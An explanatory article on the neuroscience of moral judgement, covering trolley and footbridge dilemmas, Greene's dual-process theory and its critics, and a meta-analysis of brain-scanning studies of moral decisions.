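# The Neuroscience of Moral Judgement and What It Shows About Correctness

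## Moral dilemmas, the brain regions involved and the question of correctness

The neuroscience of moral judgement is the study of what happens in the brain when a person judges an act right, wrong, permissible or forbidden. Researchers scan healthy volunteers as they make these judgements, compare the judgements of people with and without brain injuries, and briefly alter brain activity with magnetic pulses, weak currents or drugs. Much of the best-known work uses sacrificial dilemmas, imagined cases in which harming one person would save several others. Experimenters borrowed these from moral philosophers, and two have shaped the field more than any others.

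### The trolley driver and the footbridge

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one. She compared this case with that of a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages. The judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This would also sacrifice one person to save five, but most people find it appalling.

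Foot's explanation was that our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few as possible. The judge would injure one man to help five others, which is much harder to justify.

In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) raised a problem for Foot's account by replacing the driver with a passer-by standing next to a switch. If the passer-by leaves the switch alone, she kills nobody but fails to save five people. Foot's account implies that she ought to leave it alone, yet Thomson thought it clear that she may throw it. Thomson then described the footbridge case, in which a trolley is heading for five workmen and you are on a bridge over the track, next to a very heavy man leaning over the railing. If you shoved him onto the track, his body would stop the trolley. Everyone Thomson asked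 thought the shove was wrong.

Later surveys support the contrast, though less neatly than the standard summary ("people turn the trolley but won't push the man") suggests. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put versions of both cases to visitors to a website in 2003 and 2004. Of those who answered, 89% judged it permissible for a passenger to turn a runaway train towards one person, and 11% judged it permissible to shove the man. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 people and got country averages of 81% for the switch and 51% for the footbridge. The wording doesn't obviously explain the higher footbridge figure, since they asked what the man in the story *should* do, which is if anything a more demanding question than what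 he *may* do. The sample might explain some of it, because roughly a third were young, college-educated men who had volunteered for a popular online experiment. In all 42 countries, more people accepted the switch than the footbridge.

Since the numbers of lives are the same, something else must produce the difference, and there are too many candidates. Hauser and colleagues point out that the man who shoves makes physical contact with his victim, and that he introduces a new threat, whereas the passenger only redirects an existing one. Another candidate is the distinction between harming someone as a means and harming them as a side effect. Thomson tests for this by imagining that the one person vanished just before the agent acted. The passer-by at the switch could still save the five, but without the heavy man on the footbridge, nothing could stop the trolley.

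Thomson gave up "using a person" as the explanation after considering a case in which the side track loops back to the main line. The trolley would come back and hit the five unless the single workman's body stopped it, so the passer-by does need him. Thomson couldn't believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference. She proposed instead that the passer-by makes an existing threat fall on fewer people, by a means (turning a trolley) that doesn't in itself violate anyone's rights. Shoving a man violates his rights even if he lands unhurt.

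All of these features differ between the two cases, so any of them could be responsible for a difference in how brains respond.

### Utilitarian and deontological theories

Utilitarians judge acts by their results. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill defended the classic version, on which an act is right only if no alternative would produce a better balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone's equally. Utilitarianism is the most familiar form of consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter. Consequentialists disagree about which consequences are good. If saving four extra lives is all that is at stake, a utilitarian will treat the trolley and footbridge cases alike. She will also think the sacrifice is required, because she thinks it is wrong not to bring about the best result.

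Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results. In the forms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) treats as most familiar, you may not commit certain wrongs even to prevent other people from committing more wrongs of the same kind. Some deontologists base this on the agent, particularly on what she intends or does. Others base it on the victim's rights, such as a right not to be used for other people's benefit without consent. Neither group has to object to turning the trolley, because the workman's death plays no part in saving the five and nobody need intend it. Deontologists don't generally ignore numbers either. When the only question is whom to rescue, many of them would rescue the larger group.

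Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice the *utilitarian answer* and refusing it the *deontological answer*. These labels can mislead, because someone who gives a utilitarian answer need not be a utilitarian. Foot and Thomson both approved of turning the trolley, but they justified it by appealing to duties or rights that a utilitarian would not recognise as basic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* also divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. They include the claims that only consequences matter, that pleasure is the only good, that one must bring about the best outcome and not merely a decent one, and that a benefit to a stranger counts as much as the same benefit to anyone else. Someone can approve of the trolley driver's turning the trolley while believing that she owes her own children more than she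 owes strangers, that a promise binds her even when breaking it would do slightly more good, and that she may keep most of her salary. Each of these beliefs conflicts with classic utilitarianism, but the trolley dilemma doesn't test any of them.

Refusing to push does not show that someone rejects consequentialism, either. A utilitarian might refuse because she doubts that a body would stop a trolley. Some consequentialists assess general rules instead of single acts, and could well favour a rule against killing bystanders.

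In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2015) goes further, arguing that the answers researchers classify as utilitarian lack essential features of a utilitarian outlook, and that ordinary moral notions explain them better. Even readers who find this too strong should apply the label only to the answers, not to the people who give them.

### The brain regions

Moral judgement engages a large part of the brain. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler, 2012) surveys several areas of the frontal and temporal lobes, along with deeper structures. The six regions below come up most often in research on dilemmas.

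| Region | Where it lies | Some of what it does outside morality |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) | Lower middle part of the frontal lobe, above the eye sockets | Weighs up options such as foods or sums of money; helps to regulate emotion; helps people learn that something they once feared is now safe |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) | Upper outer part of the frontal lobe | Holds information in mind for a few seconds; keeps track of rules; helps override habits |
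| Temporoparietal junction (TPJ) | Where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, above and behind the ear | Works out what other people believe or intend; shifts attention to unexpected events |
| Amygdala | A small, almond-shaped structure deep in each temporal lobe | Learns what predicts danger; responds to frightened faces; strengthens memory for emotional events |
| Posterior cingulate cortex and precuneus | Neighbouring areas towards the back of the brain, on the inner surfaces where the two halves face each other | Recall of one's own past; imagining scenes; mind-wandering |
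| Anterior cingulate cortex | The same inner surfaces, towards the front | Registers errors and clashes between possible responses; contributes to the unpleasantness of pain |

The borders of these brain regions are approximate. Researchers draw the edge of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) in different places, and some papers use other names, such as the angular gyrus, for parts of the temporoparietal junction (TPJ).

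Heinzelmann and colleagues note that every region researchers have linked to moral judgement also has other functions. This makes it risky to infer a particular mental process from activity in a region, a step known as *reverse inference*. If the amygdala responds to a dilemma, fear is one possible reason, but the amygdala also responds to other things. The inference can still be worth making, but it yields a probability that depends on how selectively the region responds.

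### What scans, injuries and stimulation can show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer the activity of neurons. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, the body sends them more oxygen-rich blood than they use. Oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood have different magnetic properties, so the scanner's signal from that patch rises slightly, peaking about five seconds later. The scanner records this signal for tens of thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, each of which typically contains hundreds of thousands of neurons.

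The signal from one voxel in one condition means little by itself, because the whole brain is active all the time. Researchers therefore compute a *contrast*:

contrast = average activity in condition A − average activity in condition B

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a voxel's signal averages 1.2% above its resting level while people read dilemmas like the footbridge, and 0.9% above while they read dilemmas like the trolley driver. The contrast is the difference, 0.3 percentage points. The researchers repeat this subtraction for every voxel in every volunteer, then test whether each difference is reliably above zero across the group. They also have to correct for the number of tests, because with 50,000 voxels and the usual 5% threshold, about 2,500 voxels would appear active by chance alone.

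When a paper describes a region as active during moral judgement, this means *more active than in the comparison condition*. A region that is equally active in both conditions won't appear in the results, however important it is. A region can also appear because its activity fell in the comparison condition. This may happen with the posterior cingulate, which tends to become less active when people concentrate on a demanding task. If the dilemmas in the two conditions differ in length, difficulty or vividness, the contrast will also reflect those differences.

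Even with better-matched dilemmas, scans could not show that brain activity changed a person's verdict, only that the two are associated. The experimenter decides which dilemma appears on the screen, so a well-designed scan can show that the dilemma changed the activity. But the activity might have helped to produce the verdict, or it might be a reaction to a verdict the person had already reached, or both might result from something else, such as how upsetting the story was. Comparing the trials on which people accepted the sacrifice with those on which they refused doesn't help much, because the volunteers' own choices determine which trials fall into each group.

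To find out whether a brain region affects moral judgement, researchers have to see how judgements differ when the region is changed, for example by injury. If people with damage to one area judge differently from both healthy people and people with damage elsewhere, that area probably contributes to normal judgement. The comparison with other patients matters because any serious brain injury can leave someone tired, slow or distressed.

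Brain injuries are imprecise evidence, though, because they rarely stop at anatomical borders and can cut the fibres connecting intact regions. Researchers also seldom know how a patient would have judged the same dilemmas before the injury, and some patients have had years to adapt.

Stimulation avoids several of these problems. Researchers can apply magnetic pulses or weak electrical currents through the scalp, randomly assign people to real or sham stimulation, and compare their answers. But the effects are usually small and brief, the current spreads to neighbouring tissue, and the standard methods can't directly target deep structures such as the amygdala without affecting the tissue above them.

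Even clear evidence that a brain region affects moral verdicts does not establish what the region contributes. Damage might change someone's verdict by dulling an emotion or by making the story harder to picture.

### How people judge and which judgements are right

The footbridge dilemma raises two questions. The first, why so many people refuse to push, is a question for psychology and neuroscience. One prominent answer is Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, on which automatic emotional responses favour refusing and controlled reasoning favours pushing. The second question is whether people are right to refuse. Heinzelmann and colleagues also distinguish how people do judge from how they ought to judge. They are most interested in a question that combines the two, why people fall short of what morality requires, and they acknowledge that asking it assumes something about what morality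 requires.

Both questions concern *judgement*. How someone would behave on an actual bridge is a separate matter, which Hauser and colleagues explicitly set aside.

In some fields, it is easy to move from explaining how people make a judgement to assessing how well they make it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Psychologists can call this an error because they can measure the lines with a ruler. The ruler provides an *independent standard*, a way of telling which answers are right that doesn't rely on the process being assessed. Whether moral judgement has such a standard is disputed, and the dispute bears on whether facts about the brain could ever count for or against a moral verdict.

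The trolley cases don't provide a standard for checking whether a moral judgement is correct. For decades Thomson held that the passer-by may turn the trolley, and she considered this premise firm enough to refute other people's theories. She later concluded that the passer-by may not turn it.

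## The first brain scans of moral dilemmas and the dual-process theory

Researchers don't need to settle what the passer-by ought to do in order to study why most people accept hitting the switch but reject pushing the man off the footbridge. Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) took up this psychological question in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*. Philosophers had spent decades looking for a principle that separates the two cases and survives counterexamples such as Thomson's loop, but they hadn't agreed on one. Yet people with no interest in philosophy separate the cases easily, so they probably aren't applying a principle that they could state. Greene's team proposed that the thought of pushing a man to his death upsets people more than the thought of hitting a switch, and that this reaction leads them to say no.

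### Sorting the dilemmas

The obvious test is to scan people while they consider each case and compare the results. But the signal from a single story is too noisy, so the team needed about twenty dilemmas like the footbridge and about twenty like the trolley. That required a rule for what makes a dilemma "like the footbridge", which was the very thing philosophers couldn't agree on. As Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, later put it, the team "hazarded a guess". Two coders read each moral dilemma and classed it as *personal* if the proposed act met three conditions:

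1. One could reasonably expect the act to cause serious bodily harm.
2. The harm would fall on a particular person, or on members of a particular group.
3. The harm would not come from deflecting an existing threat onto somebody else.

Every other moral dilemma counted as *impersonal*. The team later shortened the test to "me hurt you". The third condition corresponds to "me". In the team's terms, someone who shoves a man "authors" the harm, while someone who diverts a trolley only "edits" it.

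The rule produced two rather mixed groups. The personal dilemmas included the footbridge, a surgeon's theft of one person's organs to save five, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. They also included stories in which the harm would save nobody, such as one where a young architect considers pushing a hated boss off a building. The impersonal dilemmas included the trolley, keeping the money in a lost wallet, and voting for a policy that would probably cause more deaths than the alternative. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), the philosopher Selim Berker points out that the trolley story made the volunteer the driver. The researchers never tested the case Thomson changed her mind about, in which a passer-by is at the switch.

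A third group of stories had no moral content and involved choices such as whether to take a bus or a train, or which of two coupons to use in a shop. Berker estimates that twelve of the twenty involved choices with completely obvious answers, such as whether to harvest twenty bushels of turnips instead of ten, and that only two were real dilemmas. The non-moral stories were therefore a poor match for the moral ones in difficulty, though Berker adds that later researchers could easily fix this.

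### The two experiments of 2001

In each experiment, nine undergraduates lay in a scanner and read roughly sixty of these stories at their own pace. On the last screen of each story, they pressed one of two buttons to judge whether some act was "appropriate". The team compared brain activity in the about sixteen seconds around each answer.

| Region | Personal dilemmas compared with the other two kinds, first experiment | Second experiment |
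|---|---|---|
| Medial frontal gyrus, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe | More active | Same result |
| Posterior cingulate | More active | Same result |
| Angular gyrus, both sides (the team later relabelled this as the superior temporal sulcus) | More active | Same result |
| Parietal lobe, both sides | Less active | Same result |
| Right middle frontal gyrus, part of the dlPFC | Less active | No difference |

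Earlier studies had linked the first three regions to emotion and the last two to working memory. Greene's team concluded that personal dilemmas engage emotions more than impersonal ones do. Because most of these regions responded similarly to impersonal moral dilemmas and non-moral questions, the team also thought that people handle the two in much the same way.

This is an instance of reverse inference, and one of the team's own checks makes it look weaker. The team worried that more upsetting words in the personal dilemmas might explain the extra activity, so they asked five volunteers to name the colours in which emotional and neutral words appeared. The emotional words, many of them taken from the dilemmas, produced no significant extra activity in the three regions. This rules out that explanation, but it also means these supposedly emotional regions did not respond to one kind of emotional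 material.

The scans also produced no usable signal from the orbitofrontal cortex, the underside of the frontal lobe. This area overlaps with what many researchers call the vmPFC, which later became central to the study of moral judgement, so the experiments that started the field could measure only part of that region.

The second experiment also measured how long people took to answer. On personal dilemmas, people took an average of 6.8 seconds to answer "appropriate" and 5.0 seconds to answer "inappropriate". There was no significant difference on the other two kinds of story. The team had predicted this by analogy with the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink color when the word "red" is printed in green, because they read the word automatically and have to suppress it. If people have an automatic aversion to pushing the man, those who approve of pushing him should need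 extra time to overcome it.

The response times mattered to the argument because the brain scans could show only that emotion accompanies personal dilemmas. If the aversion slowed down people who answered against it, that would suggest it also affects the verdict.

Greene's team called their conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and said they had not shown any moral judgement to be right or wrong.

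### Difficult cases and utilitarian answers

In the 2001 scans, brain activity differed between stories. But the scans offered no evidence that accepting and refusing a sacrifice engage different regions, as Quinlan and Cohen observe in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025). Greene, Nystrom and colleagues looked for that evidence in a larger group of 41 people in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004). They scanned 32 new volunteers and pooled the results with those of the nine from the second experiment of 2001.

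They first compared difficult and easy personal dilemmas, measuring difficulty by how long the volunteer took to answer. The dilemma about killing the hated boss is easy, since almost everyone refuses at once. The crying baby dilemma is hard. Enemy soldiers are searching for you and several other people, your baby starts to cry, and the soldiers will find and kill everyone, including the baby, unless you smother it. The anterior cingulate and the dlPFC were more active on difficult dilemmas. The team took the anterior cingulate activity as a sign that two responses were in conflict, and the dlPFC activity as a sign that people were using deliberate control to resolve the conflict.

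That comparison is hard to interpret on its own. People spend longer reading, thinking and hesitating on slow trials, and the anterior cingulate tends to be more active on those trials even in tasks unrelated to morality. Berker notes that neuroscientists hadn't settled what this region does and that detecting conflict was only one hypothesis. Greene responds that the 2004 paper acknowledged other interpretations and cited the research that favoured the conflict interpretation.

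The second comparison is more informative because it covered only the difficult personal dilemmas and compared brain activity by the answer people gave. The dlPFC and parts of the parietal lobe were more active when volunteers gave the utilitarian answer than when they gave the deontological one. This was the first scanning evidence to connect the answer with a region that people use for deliberate control. It had the weakness of any comparison in which the volunteers sort themselves. But it avoids the main problem with the 2001 contrast, because it leaves out stories like the one about a murdered boss.

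With more volunteers, the team also detected extra activity in the amygdala during personal dilemmas, which the first experiments had missed.

### The dual-process theory

Greene and his colleagues combined these findings into the dual-process theory of moral judgement. It distinguishes two kinds of mental process. Emotional processes use representations that automatically push a person towards or away from doing something. What the team call "cognitive" processes, with the quotation marks, use neutral representations that don't trigger any particular behaviour by themselves. Emotional processes are usually fast and suited to particular situations. "Cognitive" ones are usually slower and more flexible, and people rely on them for abstract reasoning and self-control. Applied to a sacrificial dilemma, the theory runs as follows:

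1. The person imagines the proposed act. If it resembles shoving someone to his death, it sets off an automatic negative emotional response. Hitting a switch sets off a much weaker response or none.
2. The person also works out the consequences by a controlled process, and notices that the act would leave more people alive. This favours the sacrifice.
3. If the emotional response is weak, nothing much opposes the controlled process, and the person gives the utilitarian answer. This is what usually happens with the switch.
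4. If the emotional response is strong, the two conflict. The emotional response usually wins, and the person gives the deontological answer. This is what usually happens with the footbridge.
5. Someone who gives the utilitarian answer to the footbridge has used deliberate control to override the emotional response.

The idea that reason and passion compete to decide our moral verdicts is old. Berker points out that Hume already described it as a commonplace in the eighteenth century, before arguing against it. Philosophers usually associate deontology with reason, because of Kant, and utilitarianism with sentiment. Greene's new idea was to reverse this. His team speculated that utilitarianism is controversial because the two systems compete in the brain.

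If the theory is right, brain regions involved in emotion should be more active during dilemmas like the footbridge case, and regions involved in control should be more active when people give utilitarian answers to those dilemmas. Those answers should also be slower. A distracting task should interfere with utilitarian answers more than with deontological ones, and brain damage that dulls emotion should make utilitarian answers more common.

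The dual-process theory doesn't specify which feature of the footbridge case triggers the emotion. Greene lists several possibilities, including that the harm is intentional, is more direct or involves physical contact. He therefore says the theory could be completely right even if "me hurt you" is completely wrong. He also grants that the reverse is possible, because a single system that weighed the three "me hurt you" conditions and the number of lives saved could in principle do everything the theory assigns to two. So the fact that people accept the switch and refuse the footbridge isn't by itself evidence for two processes. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as scans, response times and brain damage.

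### The response times

The difference between 6.8 and 5.0 seconds was the first piece of that evidence to fail. McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) went back to the original data in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* and found that a small number of stories had produced the whole effect. In these stories, such as the one about the hated boss, a horrible act has no serious justification, and almost everyone rejected it quickly.

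An example with invented numbers shows how this creates an illusion. Ten people answer two dilemmas. The first is hard: five accept the act, five refuse, and everyone takes 7 seconds. The second is the boss on the building, and all ten refuse in 4 seconds. The average time for accepting is 7 seconds. The average time for refusing is

(5 × 7 + 10 × 4) ÷ 15 = 5 seconds.

Refusing looks two seconds faster, although both answers took the same time on the only dilemma that divided people. Berker proposes calculating the difference within each dilemma first and then averaging those differences. When Greene's team removed the stories with no real conflict from the 2001 data, no reliable difference in response time remained.

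The 2001 paper included a check against a different problem, that people might be slow to approve of pushing the man merely because approval is an unusual answer. The team added dilemmas such as the crying baby, where most volunteers accepted the act, and found that these majority answers were also slow compared with majority refusals in stories like the footbridge. But these are answers to different stories, so if the crying baby is simply a harder problem, people will take longer over it whichever answer they give.

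Greene called the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work" and agreed that the original effect was an artefact. (Liane Young, a psychologist who later worked on patients with frontal damage, had already found the same flaw and told him privately.) But he objected to Berker's claim that the original analysis was statistically invalid. In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), a work in progress that he circulated to colleagues, Greene replies that the analysis was a standard one. It guarded against the result being due to a few unusual people, but the team should also have run a second analysis to guard against its being due to a few unusual stories. He seems right that "invalid" is too strong a word for a standard test, though the finding still doesn't stand.

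Greene claims that better evidence has since replaced it, mainly from an experiment in which a distracting task slowed down utilitarian answers but not deontological ones. He acknowledges that this doesn't explain why utilitarian answers aren't slower without the distraction, if they require people to override an emotion.

Greene replies that the average combines two groups. He divided the volunteers in the distraction experiment by how often they gave utilitarian answers, and looked at how quickly they answered without the distraction. Those who rarely gave utilitarian answers were slower when they did, as the theory implies, but those who often gave them were faster when they did. Greene suggests that some additional process speeds up the habitual utilitarians.

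A simpler explanation is that people are quick to give whichever answer they usually give, which would produce both results without any appeal to emotion and control. If so, volunteers who gave more answers of either kind should have given them faster. Greene found this for utilitarian answers but not for deontological ones, and left the matter for future research. The theory originally implied that utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas would be slower, but the version that fits the data implies this only for some people.

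### The posterior cingulate

The 2004 scans also showed more activity in the posterior cingulate when people gave utilitarian answers to difficult personal dilemmas. This was one of the three regions that Greene's team had treated as emotional in 2001. If its activity is a sign of emotion, then emotion contributes to utilitarian answers too, which is awkward for the dual-process theory.

The team acknowledged this in the 2004 paper and, citing Hume, suggested that all action must have some emotional basis. Berker thinks that accepting Hume's view means giving up the dual-process theory, since Hume held that moral judgements come entirely from the passions, with reason as their servant. Greene later proposed two kinds of emotion. The kind behind deontological answers works like an alarm, which demands or forbids a particular act. The kind behind utilitarian answers works more like a currency,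 so a person can weigh one amount of it against another. Berker objects that Greene's only evidence for this distinction is how the dilemmas feel to him.

In his 2010 notes, Greene responds that the paper reported 43 findings, and that some findings in any such list will be hard to interpret. The theory had predicted the dlPFC result in advance, whereas the posterior cingulate result was ambiguous because that region is also involved in many non-emotional tasks.

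This is a reasonable defence of the 2004 paper, since a result that researchers predicted deserves more weight than one they explain afterwards. But if the posterior cingulate is active in so many kinds of task, its activity during personal dilemmas in 2001 was also weak evidence of emotion. Greene can't treat the region as a marker of emotion when it is active during the footbridge dilemma and as a general-purpose region when it is active during utilitarian answers. Other regions implicated by the scans still support the theory, but one of the original three no longer does.

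### Whether the dilemmas tested the right thing

Critics have also attacked the way Greene's team sorted the stories. The philosopher Frances Kamm supplied the best-known counterexample. Five people are sitting on a lazy Susan, a revolving platform, in the path of a trolley. You can push the platform to swing them out of the way, but it will then hit and kill an innocent bystander. Kamm thinks that you may push it. Yet the push meets all three conditions for a personal dilemma. It causes serious bodily harm to a particular person, and the threat to him is new, because the platform kills him and not the trolley. If most people share Kamm's reaction, they give the utilitarian answer to a personal dilemma.

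Berker adds a version of the footbridge case in which you open a trapdoor under the heavy man by remote control. The act meets the three conditions, but nobody would call it up close and personal, so the formal test fails to capture even the intuitive idea behind it. He also finds it odd to represent deontology using only bodily harms, when deontologists are just as concerned with lying, coercion and broken promises.

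Greene accepts most of this, and has said that the criteria don't work. In a study published in 2009, his team replaced them with a narrower feature, *personal force*, which is roughly the difference between pushing someone and pressing a switch. He maintains that the original criteria were good enough for their purpose, which was to show that some moral dilemmas engage emotion more and others engage cognitive control more, not to solve the trolley problem.

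The bad sorting of the dilemmas matters quite a lot for the 2001 scans. If the personal group contains murders for convenience and the impersonal group contains lost wallets, extra activity in the personal group may reflect how vile the acts are, or how vividly the volunteers pictured them, and may have little to do with the difference between the footbridge and the trolley. The sorting matters much less for the 2004 comparison of answers, which didn't use the impersonal dilemmas.

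Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel raised a related objection in a 2008 letter to *Nature*. They asked five professional moral philosophers which of the 2001 dilemmas set a utilitarian option against a deontological one. According to Berker, a majority of the five saw such a choice in only 15 of the 41 moral dilemmas: 5 of 19 personal cases and 10 of 22 impersonal ones. Elsewhere he counts 22 personal dilemmas and 19 impersonal ones, so he has probably swapped the labels. Either way, most of the dilemmas in both groups failed this test.

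Greene replies that the team never intended all 41 stories to include a utilitarian option, which is true, though it raises the question of why the analysis included the others. He also argues that the philosophers' standard was too strict, because it counted an answer as utilitarian only if nothing except utilitarianism could justify it. Greene doesn't need that standard if "utilitarian answer" is merely a label for accepting the sacrifice, but he would need it to conclude that the scans had located utilitarian *reasoning*. He also notes that when Koenigs and colleagues, who had tested patients with vmPFC damage, reanalysed their results using only five dilemmas that the philosophers had approved, the patients still gave more utilitarian answers than other people.

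### What an answer says and how intuitive it is

The most serious challenge from brain-scanning research came in 2012. In dilemmas like the footbridge, the utilitarian answer is also the one that most people find counterintuitive. So the dlPFC might be more active when people give that answer only because it is more active whenever people go against their first reaction, whether or not their answer is utilitarian.

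In *On the Wrong Track* (2012), Kahane describes a scanning study that he and his colleagues designed to separate the two. They needed dilemmas in which the deontological answer is the counterintuitive one, so they used cases where a lie would prevent harm, since most people think you should tell the lie. To check, they asked 18 non-philosophers for their unreflective verdicts and classed an answer as intuitive if at least 13 gave it. This produced four kinds of answer.

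| Dilemma | Utilitarian answer | Deontological answer |
|---|---|---|
| Push a man off a footbridge to save several others | Push (counterintuitive) | Don't push (intuitive) |
| Tell a lie to prevent harm | Lie (intuitive) | Don't lie (counterintuitive) |

If the dual-process theory connects brain activity with the content of an answer, refusing to lie should produce activity similar to refusing to push, because both are deontological. If it instead connects brain activity with how intuitive an answer is, refusing to lie should produce activity similar to agreeing to push, because both go against most people's first reaction.

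A separate group of volunteers then answered both kinds of dilemma in the scanner, and the results fit the second pattern. Brain activity was very similar when volunteers refused to lie and when they agreed to push. Kahane reports that intuitiveness accounted for almost all of the differences in brain activity and behaviour between utilitarian and deontological answers.

Greene has evidence that points the other way. In his 2010 notes, he describes a scanning study, unpublished at the time, that compared refusing to push the man off the footbridge with refusing to turn a trolley *away* from one person and onto five. Nearly everyone would find both refusals obvious, so they hardly differ in intuitiveness, but only the second follows from counting lives. Refusing to turn the trolley was associated with more activity in the dlPFC, and refusing to push with more activity in the medial prefrontal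 cortex. In 2014, Greene and two co-authors published a reply to Kahane's study, in which they disputed whether refusing to lie in these cases is counterintuitive.

The comparison of refusals suggests that something besides intuitiveness matters. But, like the 2001 scans, it is weakened by comparing responses to different stories, one of which involves shoving someone. Rejecting the trade of five lives for one may also take more arithmetic than recoiling from a push, in which case the dlPFC activity would reflect the counting. Greene would presumably accept that explanation, since he thinks the controlled process does the counting.

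It seems best to split the dual-process theory into two claims. The first is that people often react quickly to a moral case and sometimes override that reaction with effort. Kahane's results fit this claim well. The second is that quick reactions favour deontological answers and effort favours utilitarian ones. His results suggest that this pairing holds for dilemmas like the footbridge because of how researchers chose the dilemmas, and that it fails for at least some others.

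In *Cold or calculating?*, Wiech, Kahane and colleagues (2013) found that two traits go with counterintuitive utilitarian answers to dilemmas like the footbridge. One is *need for cognition*, a liking for effortful thinking, as Greene would expect. The other is *psychoticism*, which involves low empathic concern and antisocial tendencies. While people gave these answers, only psychoticism went with reduced activity in the subgenual cingulate, a region that earlier research had linked to empathy and guilt. So one person may agree to push the man after a struggle, and another because the idea never bothered him much. The dual-process theory can explain the second person's answer by a weak emotional response in step 1, but that answer isn't evidence of deliberate control.

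### How the vmPFC might combine the two

In the original theory, either emotion or reasoning prevailed, but the theory did little to explain how the brain decides between them. In 2014, Amitai Shenhav and Greene investigated this by scanning volunteers as they considered dilemmas. For some dilemmas, the volunteers judged which option would do the most good, for others which option felt worse, and for the rest they gave an overall moral verdict. Activity in the amygdala tracked how bad the harmful act felt. The vmPFC was more active during overall verdicts than during the other two judgements.

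Shenhav and Greene concluded that the amygdala supplies an emotional assessment of the act, and that the vmPFC combines it with an assessment of the consequences to reach an overall judgement. This fits the vmPFC's role in weighing options outside morality. The two processes are also less opposed on this account than in the original theory, because they contribute to a joint decision.

Hu and Jiang (2014) commented on the study in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, where they favour the view that the region instead helps to regulate emotion. The two proposals are hard to tell apart using scans, because a person who is reaching an overall verdict on an upsetting case may well be regulating their emotions too.

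Evidence from patients with brain damage may not distinguish Shenhav and Greene's account from the older view that the vmPFC helps generate the emotional response itself. If the vmPFC generates the aversion to pushing, patients who have lost the region should feel less aversion and be readier to push. If the vmPFC only combines that aversion with other considerations, these patients might feel it just as strongly, but it would influence their verdict less, so they should also be readier to push.

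## What many scanning studies show together

Most of the arguments over the dual-process theory concern a few experiments, one of which had only nine volunteers. Many other laboratories have scanned people making moral judgements since 2001, and several teams have pooled the results to see which brain regions are repeatedly active.

### How researchers pool brain scans

Researchers rarely publish complete brain maps. They usually publish a table of *peaks*, the coordinates of the points where activity differed most between two conditions. Activation likelihood estimation (ALE) checks whether the peaks from different studies lie closer together than chance would put them. It works like this:

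1. Convert all the coordinates to one standard brain template, so that the same three numbers always refer to the same place.
2. Turn each peak into a three-dimensional bell curve. The probability of activity is highest at the reported point and falls with distance, which allows for measurement error and for differences between brains. Larger studies get narrower curves, because they locate a peak more precisely.
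3. For each study, give every voxel the probability that it gets from the nearest peak.
4. At each voxel, combine the studies' probabilities (p₁, p₂ and so on) into the probability that at least one study's activity really lay there.
5. Compare these scores with the scores that randomly scattered peaks would produce, and keep only the clusters that are too large to put down to chance.

The formula for the fourth step is

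ALE = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In an invented example, a voxel has probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 from three studies. Its score is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.049. A voxel with 0.02 from one study and zero from the others scores only 0.02.

The score measures how closely studies agree on the location of activity differences. It ignores the size of those differences, and a study that found no difference in a region reports no peak there. A blank area on the map means only that peaks didn't cluster there. Because each study compares two conditions, the region may have been equally active in both.

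### Which regions recur

Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) pooled 50 articles in *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non-Dilemma Contexts*. Volunteers faced moral dilemmas in 22 of the articles and judged cases without a dilemma in the other 28. The cases without a dilemma were often plain transgressions, such as killing someone for money, though a good many of these studies asked about admirable acts instead. Fu and colleagues give totals of 713 people for the dilemmas and 755 for the other tasks, but the samples they list for the individual articles add up to 568 and 636, so the totals seem to count some people more than once.

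Both kinds of task produced clusters in the precuneus, the TPJ on both sides, and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC), which lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobe above the vmPFC. The tasks without a dilemma also produced clusters in the vmPFC, the left orbitofrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate and the right temporal pole (the front tip of the temporal lobe).

Fu and colleagues also list the vmPFC, the orbitofrontal cortex and the temporal pole among the regions that both kinds of task share. That looks like a mistake, because none of the three is among the dilemma clusters. Some of the reported overlaps are also larger than the clusters that supposedly overlap, which is impossible. The precuneus cluster, for example, contains 424 voxels in each separate analysis and 697 in the overlap. The list probably comes from an analysis that pooled all 50 articles.

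When Fu and colleagues compared the two kinds of task directly, activation peaks clustered more in the dmPFC and TPJ for dilemmas, and more in the vmPFC, orbitofrontal cortex, precuneus and temporal pole for the other tasks. They suggest that people handle dilemmas more slowly and with more control, and plain cases more automatically and emotionally.

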